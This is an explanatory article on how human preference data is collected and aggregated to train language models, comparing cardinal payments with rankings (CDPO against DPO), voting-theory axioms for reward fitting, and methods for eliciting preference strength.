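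Five evaluators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labeling AI outputs, made more than 25,000 judgments. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The evaluators reported that stating a payment made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, one output fully answered a question about data structures and the other was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both outputs correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal.

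Two further checks of the data are less convincing. Whitfill and Slocum found that the payments were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the model describes errors in choosing between two given outputs and allows the gaps between different pairs to follow any distribution. Whitfill and Slocum also found that CDPO predicted payments on new pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO. This shows that the payments contain a learnable signal, though CDPO had trained on payments and DPO hadn't.

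### Tests against DPO

In the most direct test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so an evaluator could reasonably compare the models as a whole. Evaluators compared the outputs for each prompt, stated payments, and then said which model they preferred. DPO and CDPO each used the evaluators' answers about individual prompts to choose a mixture of the two models. A choice counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the evaluator preferred.

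| | CDPO correct | DPO correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 cases | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 cases in which the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The second row adds up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the evaluator is indifferent. The percentages imply 12 such ties. In the other 36 disagreements, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that payments help resolve trade-offs between prompts. Comparisons alone were also enough to find the right model five times out of six. Two features of the design may make CDPO look better than it is. First, an evaluator who has just put prices on three improvements may choose between the models by adding up those prices. Second, Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot, then expanded the one with promising results, which can inflate an estimate if the pilot data are included.

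The second experiment used simulated preferences in a normal training run. A reward model supplied the "true" utilities. DPO learned from which output in each pair had the higher reward, and CDPO learned from the exact difference. Both started from Mistral-7B, a small open model. CDPO ended with a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with a large difference in reward. Because the labels contained no errors and came from the same kind of reward model that scored the results, CDPO's gain is closer to an upper limit on what cardinal data can add than to an estimate of what it would add with human evaluators.

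The third experiment trained the same 7B model on the real payments. In the first five rows below, the score is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's implied reward was higher for the output the evaluator preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
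| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did slightly better on substance and 11 percentage points worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum think the method is working properly, because it gives up small improvements for important ones. That is a fair reading if the payments accurately reflect how much each improvement matters, although users who care mainly about tone would be worse off.

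However, both methods got barely half of all pairs right, about the same as chance. The results also varied widely with the strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty a tenth as strong, CDPO scored 65% on all pairs and DPO 50%. With a penalty 2.5 times as strong, both scored 34%, well below chance. CDPO still did better on the weighted measures at every strength, but these swings are larger than most of the differences in the table.

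The 55% increase in wins on Arena-Hard is an increase from roughly 19 wins to 30 on 500 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors. A win rate also counts every prompt equally, which Whitfill and Slocum criticize, so a higher win rate doesn't show that training gave the model better priorities. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

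No one seems to have published an independent replication of these experiments. They also don't show how much payments would improve today's far more capable models. A stronger model might face fewer trade-offs between prompts, but under a KL budget, changing its outputs more on some prompts would still mean changing them less on others.

### Comparing payments across prompts and people

Nobody in these experiments actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics to argue that stated and actual payments are usually similar. They don't have to match for choosing a model. If an evaluator exaggerates every payment by the same factor, the best model stays the same. Exaggerating more on some prompts than on others can change the result, for instance if an evaluator names a very large sum for anything medical because it seems responsible.

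The evaluators were also pricing answers to other people's questions. Someone who doesn't take the two medicines might offer little for a detailed answer about combining them. Under Whitfill and Slocum's interpretation, this is acceptable as long as the evaluators reflect what the developer cares about. If the aim is to give users the highest average utility, the offers should come from the users.

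The theorem concerns one set of preferences, but the dataset pools five people. Some evaluators stated sums of money, while others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. To combine these answers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each evaluator's answers by their standard deviation. This stops a rich or extravagant evaluator from dominating, but it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, much as the common scales for rankings did.

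The rescaling can undo the benefit of asking for payments. Suppose one evaluator reads only medical prompts, with payments that typically vary by $50, and another reads only style prompts, with payments that typically vary by $1. After rescaling, a typical medical correction counts the same as a typical style fix. Assigning prompts at random would prevent this. A developer could also give all evaluators some of the same pairs to check whether their scales match, but only one person judged each pair in the training data.

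Many developers already collect data that falls between a ranking and a payment. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book, describes scales on which evaluators record how much better one output is than another. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that ran from one output being much better to the other being much better. Yet almost everyone reduces these ratings to a chosen and a rejected output before training. Lambert adds that very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it, so outsiders can rarely test what the discarded ratings would have added.

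MultiPref is one public dataset that does keep them. Its evaluators mark each preference as slight or clear. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses it to compare several signals of preference strength, including these marks, agreement among the four people who judged each pair, and response time. Response time performed poorly, possibly because it included the time evaluators spent filling in categories and justifications. The marks avoid that problem but don't show how many slight preferences a clear one is worth. An evaluator could also mark the spelling fix as a clear preference only because the choice was easy.

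## The case for voting principles in place of total welfare

Common scales, noise models and stated payments are all ways of finding the output with the highest average utility. Many researchers who study voting reject that goal, because an average adds one person's utility to another's and rankings don't show that the two are in the same unit. They would judge a choice rule by principles that refer only to the rankings, for example that an output everybody prefers should come out ahead. Dai and Fleisig present voting principles and distortion as two separate standards, and they see principles as suited to cases with no "ground truth" to recover.

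### Why some economists refuse to add utilities

In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In the question about the two medicines, we can watch someone choose the detailed answer, B, pay for it, or accept a gamble to get it. These choices show how much that person wants B relative to other things they want, but not how their liking for B compares with someone else's liking for brevity. On this view, the claim that B's supporters value it 1,000 times as much as A's supporters value A has no testable meaning.

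Kenneth Arrow took the same position in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and studied what rankings alone could achieve. He proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking places x above y.
- The order of x and y depends only on how each person orders those two.
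- No one person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda rule breaks the third condition. Among the 100 evaluators whose majorities formed a cycle, Y had an average win rate of 55% and X had 52.5%. Suppose the 35 who ranked the outputs Y, Z, X now rank them Y, X, Z. X's average rises to 70% and Y's stays at 55%, so X overtakes Y, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y. Deciding each pair by majority meets the third condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

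In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that replacing the rankings with utilities doesn't remove the impossibility if each person's scale can still be rescaled independently of everyone else's. In 1955, John Harsanyi had proved a result more favorable to adding utilities. If individuals and the group all follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them requires comparing utilities between people, which Robbins thought impossible.

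Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) brought the principle-based approach to reward learning in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They point out that the usual statistical method treats disagreement as error around a shared truth, which makes little sense when people disagree because their values differ. Since Arrow's conditions can't all hold at once, alignment research tests methods against shorter lists of principles.

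### Unanimity

If every evaluator prefers x to y, x should get the higher reward. Bradley-Terry fitting meets this principle when each output can have any reward and every pair is compared equally often, because the fitted rewards then follow the Borda order. Anyone who ranks y above a third output also ranks x above it. So x does at least as well as y against every other output and also beats y, which gives x the higher Borda score.

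Real reward models can't learn a separate score for each output, because they have to score outputs nobody has compared. A common simplification is to make the reward a weighted sum of an output's features. Suppose three evaluators compare four outputs, each with two features. Two evaluators weight the features 1 and 3, and the third weights them −1 and 0. The evaluators make no errors, and every pair of outputs comes up equally often.

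| Output | Features | Utility for the first two evaluators | Utility for the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three evaluators prefer output 4 to output 3, but the best-fitting weights on the two features are about 0.33 and 0.21, which put output 3 ahead. The evaluators split two to one on each of the other five pairs. For a single pair with that split, the best gap in reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, because a larger gap adds more loss from the outvoted evaluator than it saves on the other two. The five disputed pairs therefore largely determine both weights. Outputs 3 and 4 have almost the same features, so putting them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss. If each output had its own score, not one computed from its features, the fit could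 have raised output 4's score alone.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that this failure can occur with a broad class of convex losses, including the one RLHF uses. (As Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note, the published proof contains a wrong value, but correcting it saves the theorem.)

The problem persists with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. For polynomials, they place enough disputed outputs to determine every coefficient, then add one more very close to an existing output, which takes 112 outputs at degree 10. They conjecture that the result also holds for transformers, the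 networks behind language models, if the architecture is fixed.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared outputs all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Turning the fitted weights toward an evaluator's own weights, without changing their overall size, then always reduces that evaluator's loss. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights toward that preference would bring them closer to every evaluator's weights and reduce everyone's loss, so it wouldn't be the best fit. A developer can rescale the differences to equal length, but covering all directions evenly may require new comparisons.

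Another option is to change the rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues fill the places in a ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider only the outputs that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the most majority wins. This works if each evaluator's own ranking fits a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition by adding a separate correction to each output's reward and making the total correction as small as possible. The corrections don't carry over to new outputs, so they also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes by itself. On one set of real preference data, the linear part violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

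These failures may matter little for average utility. In the example, ranking output 3 above output 4 lowers nobody's utility by more than 0.02, and the proofs for polynomials and networks also use two outputs with nearly the same features. Large groups of evaluators also seldom agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the principle matters more when the "voters" are a few written criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. A model that ranks the less helpful and less honest of two answers higher clearly has a fault, whether or not one accepts adding utilities.

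### Near-duplicates

Adding a paraphrase of an existing output tells the developer almost nothing new about what evaluators want, so it shouldn't change the rewards much. The Borda rule fails this test. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of Y to the circle of majorities, and the copy ties with the original:

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate with a copy of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 52.5% | 56.7% |
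| Y | 55% | 53.3% |
| Z | 42.5% | 36.7% |

X now wins, because its 65% win rate against Y counts twice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard reward fit has the same weakness. This matters in practice because the number of versions of an answer in the data depends on how the developer sampled them.

Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting each output. They treat outputs as points in a space, such as an embedding space, and set each output's weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both outputs. The resulting rewards follow a weighted average win rate, in which an opponent with close neighbors counts for less.

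For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and outputs at three of its corners. The output at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the others have 0.375 each. If a near-copy appears 0.1 away from one of the outer outputs, the copy gets 0.395 and the original falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375, and the other outer output falls only to 0.34 and the middle one to 0.24. In the circle of majorities, if X, Y and Z start with equal weights, Y and its copy share Y's third, and Y stays in first place.

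In a test with one prompt, "Describe Paris", GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played three types of evaluator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave answers about romance the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates to the data put answers about art first. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without the near-duplicates. This shows that duplicates can change the result, but not how often they do so in real training data.

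The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues note that instead of finding duplicates, the developer must decide when two answers count as close. Two answers about medicines that differ only by a "not" could be close in an embedding space, but they shouldn't share a weight.

### Majority winners

A Condorcet winner is an output that beats every other output in a head-to-head majority vote, and many voting theorists think a rule should always pick it if there is one. Under a stronger principle, pairwise majority consistency, if the majority preferences form a complete ranking without cycles, the rule must return that ranking.

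Reward fitting satisfies neither principle. Suppose 55 of 100 evaluators rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 45 rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45. The medium answer loses to the short one but beats the long one by 100 to 0. Its average win rate is therefore 72.5%, compared with 55% for the short answer. Reward fitting gives the medium answer the highest reward, even though most evaluators rank the short answer first.

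To avoid this, a developer can replace the individual votes on each pair with a single label showing the majority's choice. The proof that fitted rewards follow the Borda order also works if we set the win rate of x against y to 1 when x has a majority and 0 when it doesn't. An output's average win rate is then the share of opponents it beats, so the rewards rank outputs by their number of majority wins, as the Copeland rule does. The short answer has two wins, the medium one has one and the long one has none. The fit needs a small penalty on large rewards to keep the reward of an unbeaten answer finite.

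Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting to majority labels meets both majority principles and unanimity when each output has its own score. They use this result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well in practice. Developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair, so each label already favors one output entirely, and the fit already follows the Copeland rule.

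However, the "majority" on each pair is then one evaluator. If a different evaluator, chosen at random, judges each pair of the three answers, the short answer wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time. The fit is consistent with the recorded labels, but those labels may not match what most evaluators want. Xiao and colleagues attribute the good behavior to budget limits and recommend majority labels when several people judge each pair.

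Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable. If 51% of evaluators want one thing and 49% want another, a rule with this property must follow the 51% completely, and switch to the other side if two evaluators in a hundred change their minds. In many applications, a compromise that shifts gradually would be better.

Here is how four methods compare when each output can have its own score and every pair comes up equally often:

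| Method | Respects unanimity | Unaffected by exact copies | Picks a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward fit (Borda) | Yes | No | No |
| Reward fit with similarity weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward fit to majority labels (Copeland) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Halpern and colleagues caution that a maximal lottery can change a lot when someone adds a near-copy of an output rather than an exact copy. For example, if a policy always produces one output and someone adds a slightly better paraphrase, all the probability moves to the paraphrase, though users would hardly notice the change.

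### Win rate as the only measure

A related view is that comparisons can establish how often a policy wins and nothing more. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the clearest statement of it. They consider ways of scoring a policy against an opponent and set two conditions:

1. When there is one prompt and each side always produces the same output, the score must rise with the chance that the policy's output wins.
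2. The score of a mixture must be the weighted average of the scores of its parts, whether the mixture is of policies, prompts or opponents.

Every policy is a mixture of single outputs, so under the second condition its score is an average over individual contests. The first condition determines what is averaged. Only the win rate and variants that apply some increasing function to each win probability before averaging meet both conditions. Average reward is one of these variants if choices follow a single Bradley-Terry model, but otherwise the data provide no basis for it.

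Other work supports the distinction. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's error in estimating average reward can be arbitrarily large, even with two evaluators, two outputs and unlimited comparisons. By contrast, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that comparisons can identify a policy's win rate without the Bradley-Terry model, provided they cover the relevant outputs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when that model suitably describes the data.

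But the variants don't settle how much a near-certain win should count. Suppose one model wins 99.9% of the time on one prompt and 45% on another, while a second model wins 75% on both. The second has the higher average win rate, 75% against 72.5%. If we average the log-odds of winning instead, the first scores higher, 3.4 against 1.1. Both scores meet the two conditions, and choosing between them raises a question close to the original one about strength of preference.

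Which output does best also depends on the opponent. In the circle of majorities, X does best against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. Zhang and Ranganath also found that methods that maximize win rate directly do worse in practice than the theory suggests, because they are hard to train. Training success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### What the principles allow

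The main welfare objection is that a rule can satisfy all these principles and still do great harm. Of the 100 evaluators choosing a recipe, 99 slightly prefer the peanut noodles to the pasta, and the last has a peanut allergy. If they choose without error, the noodles are the Condorcet winner, with a 99% win rate. Unanimity doesn't apply because one person disagrees, and adding copies of either recipe doesn't change the majority's choice. Every majority principle therefore selects the noodles, even though the noodles' average disutility is ten times the pasta's.

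Xiao and colleagues share some of this concern. They suggest that when 60% of voters prefer one output and 40% prefer another, the policy should produce the outputs in those proportions so that it doesn't ignore the minority. In the recipe example, the person with the allergy would get the pasta one time in a hundred.

The principles also conflict with one another, even in sets much smaller than Arrow's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that training a linear reward on the majority's preference for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency whenever some linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. But they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences sometimes violates unanimity.

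Another example is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual preferences. When restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, it still satisfies separability, which means that if two groups would each get the same ranking, they should also get it when combined. But it no longer satisfies unanimity, and forcing it to do so breaks separability.

A developer therefore has to decide which principles to give up, which is difficult without considering who would be harmed and how badly. Defenders of the principles can answer that maximizing total welfare also requires a judgment. The example specifies the allergic evaluator's loss of 999, but a real developer would have only a list of votes. Choosing a common scale to turn those votes into welfare is an ethical decision about how much each person counts.

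### Where the two standards agree

The two sides can sometimes recommend the same method. Maximal lotteries meet the three principles in the table and also have the best possible welfare guarantee when each evaluator makes one comparison and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who accepts that model could use them, or their trained version, NLHF, without deciding whether utilities can be added.

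This agreement depends on applying the principles to noisy choices instead of people's underlying preferences. In the recipe example, 99 evaluators prefer the noodles by only 0.1, and the one with the allergy prefers the pasta by 999. With these gaps rescaled so that the largest is 1, and β set to 5, the 99 choose almost at random, picking the pasta 49.99% of the time, while the one with the allergy picks it 99.3% of the time. The pasta wins 50.5% of comparisons, so a maximal lottery always picks it, even though 99% of people prefer the noodles. Someone who cares about majorities of people would call this a mistake caused by noise, while a utilitarian would welcome it. If the 99 chose consistently, the lottery would pick the noodles, and the welfare guarantee would be too weak to rule that out.

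### Can we compare utilities between people?

The dispute depends on whether one evaluator's utility can be compared with another's. If it can't, average utility and the bounds on its loss have no meaning, so voting principles are the main standard left. If it can, a developer has reason to reject a principle that leads to a large loss, as in the noodle example.

Sen argued in 1970 for partial comparability, the view that we can compare people's gains and losses without putting everyone's utility on one precise scale. In his example, Nero plays his fiddle while Rome burns, and we can be confident that the other Romans lose more than Nero gains.

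The same reasoning applies to the medicines. When 51 people like brevity and 49 take the medicines, the short answer gives its supporters a total utility of 51 and the detailed one gives its supporters 49,000. The detailed answer is still better even if we have overstated the medicine takers' utilities by a factor of 900 relative to the other group's. But if the choice is between two ways to word an email, with totals of 60 and 50, an error of 20% could reverse the result. Nobody can compare strangers' feelings about an email that precisely, so a developer has good reason to use a voting principle there.

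## What a few extra questions to evaluators buy

Developers can add to evaluators' rankings without collecting a full set of utilities. They can ask evaluators to compare a second pair, pick the best of three outputs, mark strong preferences, or put a number on one or two outputs. If a few such answers remove most of the loss from using rankings alone, the dispute between rankings and cardinal data matters much less. Whether they do depends on what each answer reveals and whether evaluators can give it reliably.

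### A second comparison from the same evaluator

Suppose evaluators choose output A over output B half the time. They may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per evaluator can't distinguish these two populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly distinguishes lasting differences among people from ties hidden when evaluators must pick a winner, and says a dataset may contain both.

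A second answer from each person does separate them. If evaluators judge the pair again from scratch, indifferent people repeat their first choice only half the time. Strong opponents with a utility gap of 1 and a β of 5 repeat it 98.7% of the time. (People may remember their first answer, so a new pair that differs in the same way is a better test.)

The second answer can also improve an estimate of average utility. Suppose β is 5 and B wins about 75% of comparisons. B's average advantage could be 0.50, if half the evaluators prefer B by 1 and the rest are almost indifferent, or only 0.22, if everyone prefers B by that amount. The second answer helps distinguish these cases because evaluators repeat their choice 74% of the time in the first and 62% in the second.

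*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a developer can learn from such answers when utility is a weighted sum of an output's features. The paper assumes that every evaluator's weight vector has length 1 and that, for any direction in feature space, the developer can find two outputs that differ in that direction. Its main results also assume that evaluators answer without error.

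Under these conditions, one comparison per evaluator is enough to find the average weights, and so the output with the highest average utility. Suppose one evaluator compares many pairs that differ in random directions, and the developer averages the feature differences, taking the preferred output minus the other each time. The parts of those differences at right angles to the evaluator's weights cancel out, so the average points in the same direction as the weights. Because every evaluator's weight vector has the same length, the developer can instead average one difference from each of many evaluators and still get the average weights, multiplied by a known constant.

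This result holds even though *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, because fixing the length of the lists puts evaluators on a common scale. Without that condition, someone who started caring ten times as much about every feature would give the same error-free answers. The method therefore can't detect that the people taking the two medicines have more at stake.

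Even with the fixed length, one comparison doesn't reveal how widely utilities vary. Imagine two populations that judge outputs on two features:

- In the first, half the evaluators have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0).
- In the second, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1).

Every pair of outputs ties in both populations, but an output with features (1, 0) has a utility of 1 for half of the first population and −1 for the other half, while its utility is 0 for everyone in the second. Two questions per person can distinguish the populations. If each person compares two outputs that differ by (1, 0.2) and two that differ by (1, −0.2), everyone in the first population picks the output with more of the first feature both times or neither time, while everyone in the second picks it exactly once.

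The general proof uses the same idea. Single comparisons determine the population average of odd powers of a weight a₁, such as a₁ and a₁³, but not of a₁². Since a₁² is a₁ times a₁, two answers from each person can determine its average. Any even power is a product of two odd ones, so two comparisons per evaluator determine the whole distribution of weights. Ge and colleagues extend this result to noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

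A developer who knows how utilities are distributed among evaluators can account for inequality, for instance by scoring each output by its average utility minus half the standard deviation. An output that gives everyone 2 then scores 2, while one that gives half the evaluators 3 and the rest 1 scores 1.5. Many evaluators already answer more than one comparison, but Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically omit the identifiers that link a person's answers. Developers could keep these identifiers with very little effort.

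### Picking the best of three

Another option is to show each evaluator three outputs instead of two and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which people who like one output may also tend to like another. It proves that best-of-three choices determine this distribution, apart from a shift and a common scaling factor, while pairwise choices fit infinitely many such distributions.

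If output A, output B and a paraphrase of B all have the same average utility and spread, every pair ties, however the utilities are correlated. If evaluators' utilities for the three are unrelated, each output is the favorite of a third of evaluators. If evaluators value B and its paraphrase almost identically, A is the favorite of about half, and B and its paraphrase of about a quarter each.

The correlations mainly help with personalization, by letting a developer predict that someone who chose B will like its paraphrase, or pick a short list that covers different tastes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better personalized predictions on several real datasets. But because a normal distribution is symmetric, pairwise choices are already enough to tell which output has the higher average utility: it is the one the majority chooses. For a single decision that applies to everybody, best-of-three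 choices help most clearly when utilities follow distances and the developer uses a lottery. Cai and colleagues showed that the best guarantee in that case falls from 3 with pairwise win rates to 7/3 with best-of-three choices. No fixed choice can guarantee less than 3, even with full rankings.

### Timing the choice

Response times require no extra question. The method of Echenique and colleagues gives fast choices more weight and assumes that everyone gathers the same amount of evidence before deciding. The developer can infer that amount from how rare very fast decisions are, because their rarity depends almost entirely on it and hardly at all on how strong people's preferences are. If the model is right, the loss approaches a factor of 1 as data accumulate.

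Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated weights were about 3.6 degrees from the average of the participants' individually fitted weights. A standard fit to choices alone was off by roughly 6.5 degrees, so the method improved on an error that was already small. People can take in two payments and a delay at a glance, so the result may not carry over to choices between long answers.

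In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer can fail at this even with unlimited comparisons, and report that adding response times solves the problem. The failure comes from the network rather than the data, because under their Bradley-Terry assumption an ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's weights from enough varied comparisons.

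### Marking acceptable outputs and strong preferences

An approval question asks evaluators to mark every output that is nearly as good for them as their favorite. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals*, study such questions when dissatisfaction is measured as a distance. Each evaluator approves every output that is at most α times as far away as their favorite. For each output, their rule adds up the distances to every evaluator's nearest approved output, then picks the output with the smallest total. The developer must know the distances between outputs, but doesn't need rankings.

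In the even split between A and B, the worst case for a fixed choice of A had half the evaluators exactly at B and the other half midway between A and B. The evaluators at the midpoint approve both outputs and those at B approve only B, so the rule picks B, which is the better output in this case.

To bound the loss in general, let X be the rule's choice and B the best output:

1. Evaluator i's distance to X is at most their distance to the approved output nearest X, plus the distance from there to X. Added over all evaluators, the second part is no larger for X than the corresponding sum for B, because the rule chose X. We can therefore replace it with the distance from B to i's nearest approved output.
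2. If i approves B, this second part is zero. The first part is at most α times i's distance to their favorite, and so at most α × d(i, B).
3. If i doesn't approve B, their favorite is closer than d(i, B)/α. The first part is then less than d(i, B), and the distance from their favorite to B is less than (1 + 1/α) × d(i, B). Together they come to less than (2 + 1/α) × d(i, B).
4. The loss is therefore at most α or 2 + 1/α, whichever is larger. The two are equal when α is 1 + √2.

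The guarantee is then about 2.41. For a fixed choice based on rankings, it is 3, even if the developer also knows the distances between outputs. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that no fixed choice based on approvals and those distances can do better than 2.41. With approvals alone, the worst loss grows in proportion to the number of evaluators.

Evaluators can also add marks to a ranking. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, January 2026) studies rankings in which people mark a step between neighboring outputs when the nearer one is at most α times as far away as the next, where α is between 0 and 1. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee for a fixed choice is still 3, because people may leave every step unmarked. If everyone must mark every step that qualifies, a missing mark also gives information, and the loss can be lower.

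How much lower depends on the number of outputs, m. With mandatory marks, no fixed choice can guarantee a loss below

1 + 2 × max[α, (1 − α^k) / (1 + α^k)]

where k is m/2, rounded down. With the most favorable α, this limit is 1.83 for two outputs, 2.41 for ten and 2.87 for a hundred. Marks therefore help little in the worst case when the list is long. Abbaszadeh and colleagues found a rule that does much better when all evaluators have a strong preference near the top of their rankings, and a few exceptions don't change its guarantee much. They also show that ignoring available marks can be costly. With ten outputs and an α of ½, it can cost a factor of at least 2.8 in some cases.

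In the model of Ge and colleagues, suppose each evaluator is asked whether they strongly prefer one output to another, meaning that their utility gap exceeds a fixed threshold. For almost every threshold, one answer per person determines the whole distribution of weights. In the two populations above, half of the first but nobody in the second would report a strong preference for an output with one more unit of the first feature.

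All these results require every evaluator to apply the same threshold. To answer the approval question, evaluators must also judge whether one output is 2.4 times as bad as another, which makes sense only if they agree on what counts as no dissatisfaction. Labels such as "slight" and "clear" are easier to use, but two people may mean different things by them.

### Asking for a few utilities

The most direct method is to ask evaluators for some of the missing numbers. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) analyze a simple version. Each evaluator ranks all m outputs and states a utility for each of their top q. The developer adds up the utilities for each output, counting unstated ones as zero, and picks the output with the highest total.

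Call the chosen output Y and the best output X. The bound has a short proof:

1. X's stated total is at most Y's, because the rule picked Y.
2. An evaluator who didn't state a utility for X ranked q outputs above it, so X is worth at most the average of the q utilities they did state.
3. Adding this up over those evaluators, the missing part of X's total is at most 1/q of the stated totals of the other m − 1 outputs. None of these totals exceeds Y's, so the missing part is at most (m − 1)/q times Y's stated total.
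4. X's true total is therefore at most 1 + (m − 1)/q times Y's.

Utilities must be non-negative but have no upper limit. In the medicines example, asking everyone for the utility of their favorite gives a total of 50 for the short answer and 50,000 for the detailed one. The rule picks the detailed answer, and would still do so if 51 people preferred the short one.

With 100 outputs, one number per person guarantees only a hundredth of the best average, the same as a uniform random draw. Ten numbers bring the worst loss down to a factor of 10.9. For longer lists, Amanatidis and colleagues choose the questions more carefully. Their method asks for the utility of the favorite, then uses binary search to find how far down the ranking outputs are still worth at least, say, a tenth as much. It gives the outputs above that point the threshold value and repeats the search with other thresholds. With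 1,000 outputs, the guarantees are:

| Questions per evaluator, at most | Worst loss when asking about the top outputs | Worst loss with binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – |
| 11 | 92 | 63 |
| 21 | 49 | 20 |
| 101 | 10.9 | 3.7 |

With 100 outputs and eight questions allowed, asking about the top of the ranking has a better guarantee than binary search (13.4 compared with 20, where lower is better). Binary search is the better choice only when the list is long.

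Both methods work with rough answers. If every stated utility is between half and twice the true value, the bound for the simple method grows by at most a factor of 4. But the answers must all be in the same unit. A scale from 0 to 100 doesn't provide one, because people who like brevity may give their favorite 100, and the people who take the medicines can't go higher. An open-ended unit such as willingness to pay avoids this limit, although a dollar may be worth more to one person than to another.

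Questions about favorites can also miss serious harm. In the recipe example, let utility be 1,000 minus disutility. Ninety-nine people like the noodles best and value them at 999, and one person likes the pasta best and values it at 999. The noodles win easily, although their average utility is about 10 lower than the pasta's. The guarantee still holds, because the ratio between the two averages is only 1.01. The developer has to ask about people's least favorite output too to learn that the noodles are worth nothing to the person with the allergy.

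### How reliable are the numbers?

An evaluator who scores the same output twice may give two different numbers. If these errors are random, they average out over many evaluators. For example, if each score is typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 400 people's scores has a standard error of 1 point.

Suppose evaluators choose between two outputs by comparing the noisy scores they would have given, and the true difference is small. Their choices don't show the size of each difference, so if the errors are normally distributed, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many evaluators to detect which output is better as with scores. However, seeing two outputs side by side may make judgments more accurate. If it reduces the errors by more than about 20%, pairwise choices need fewer evaluators than scores for this task.

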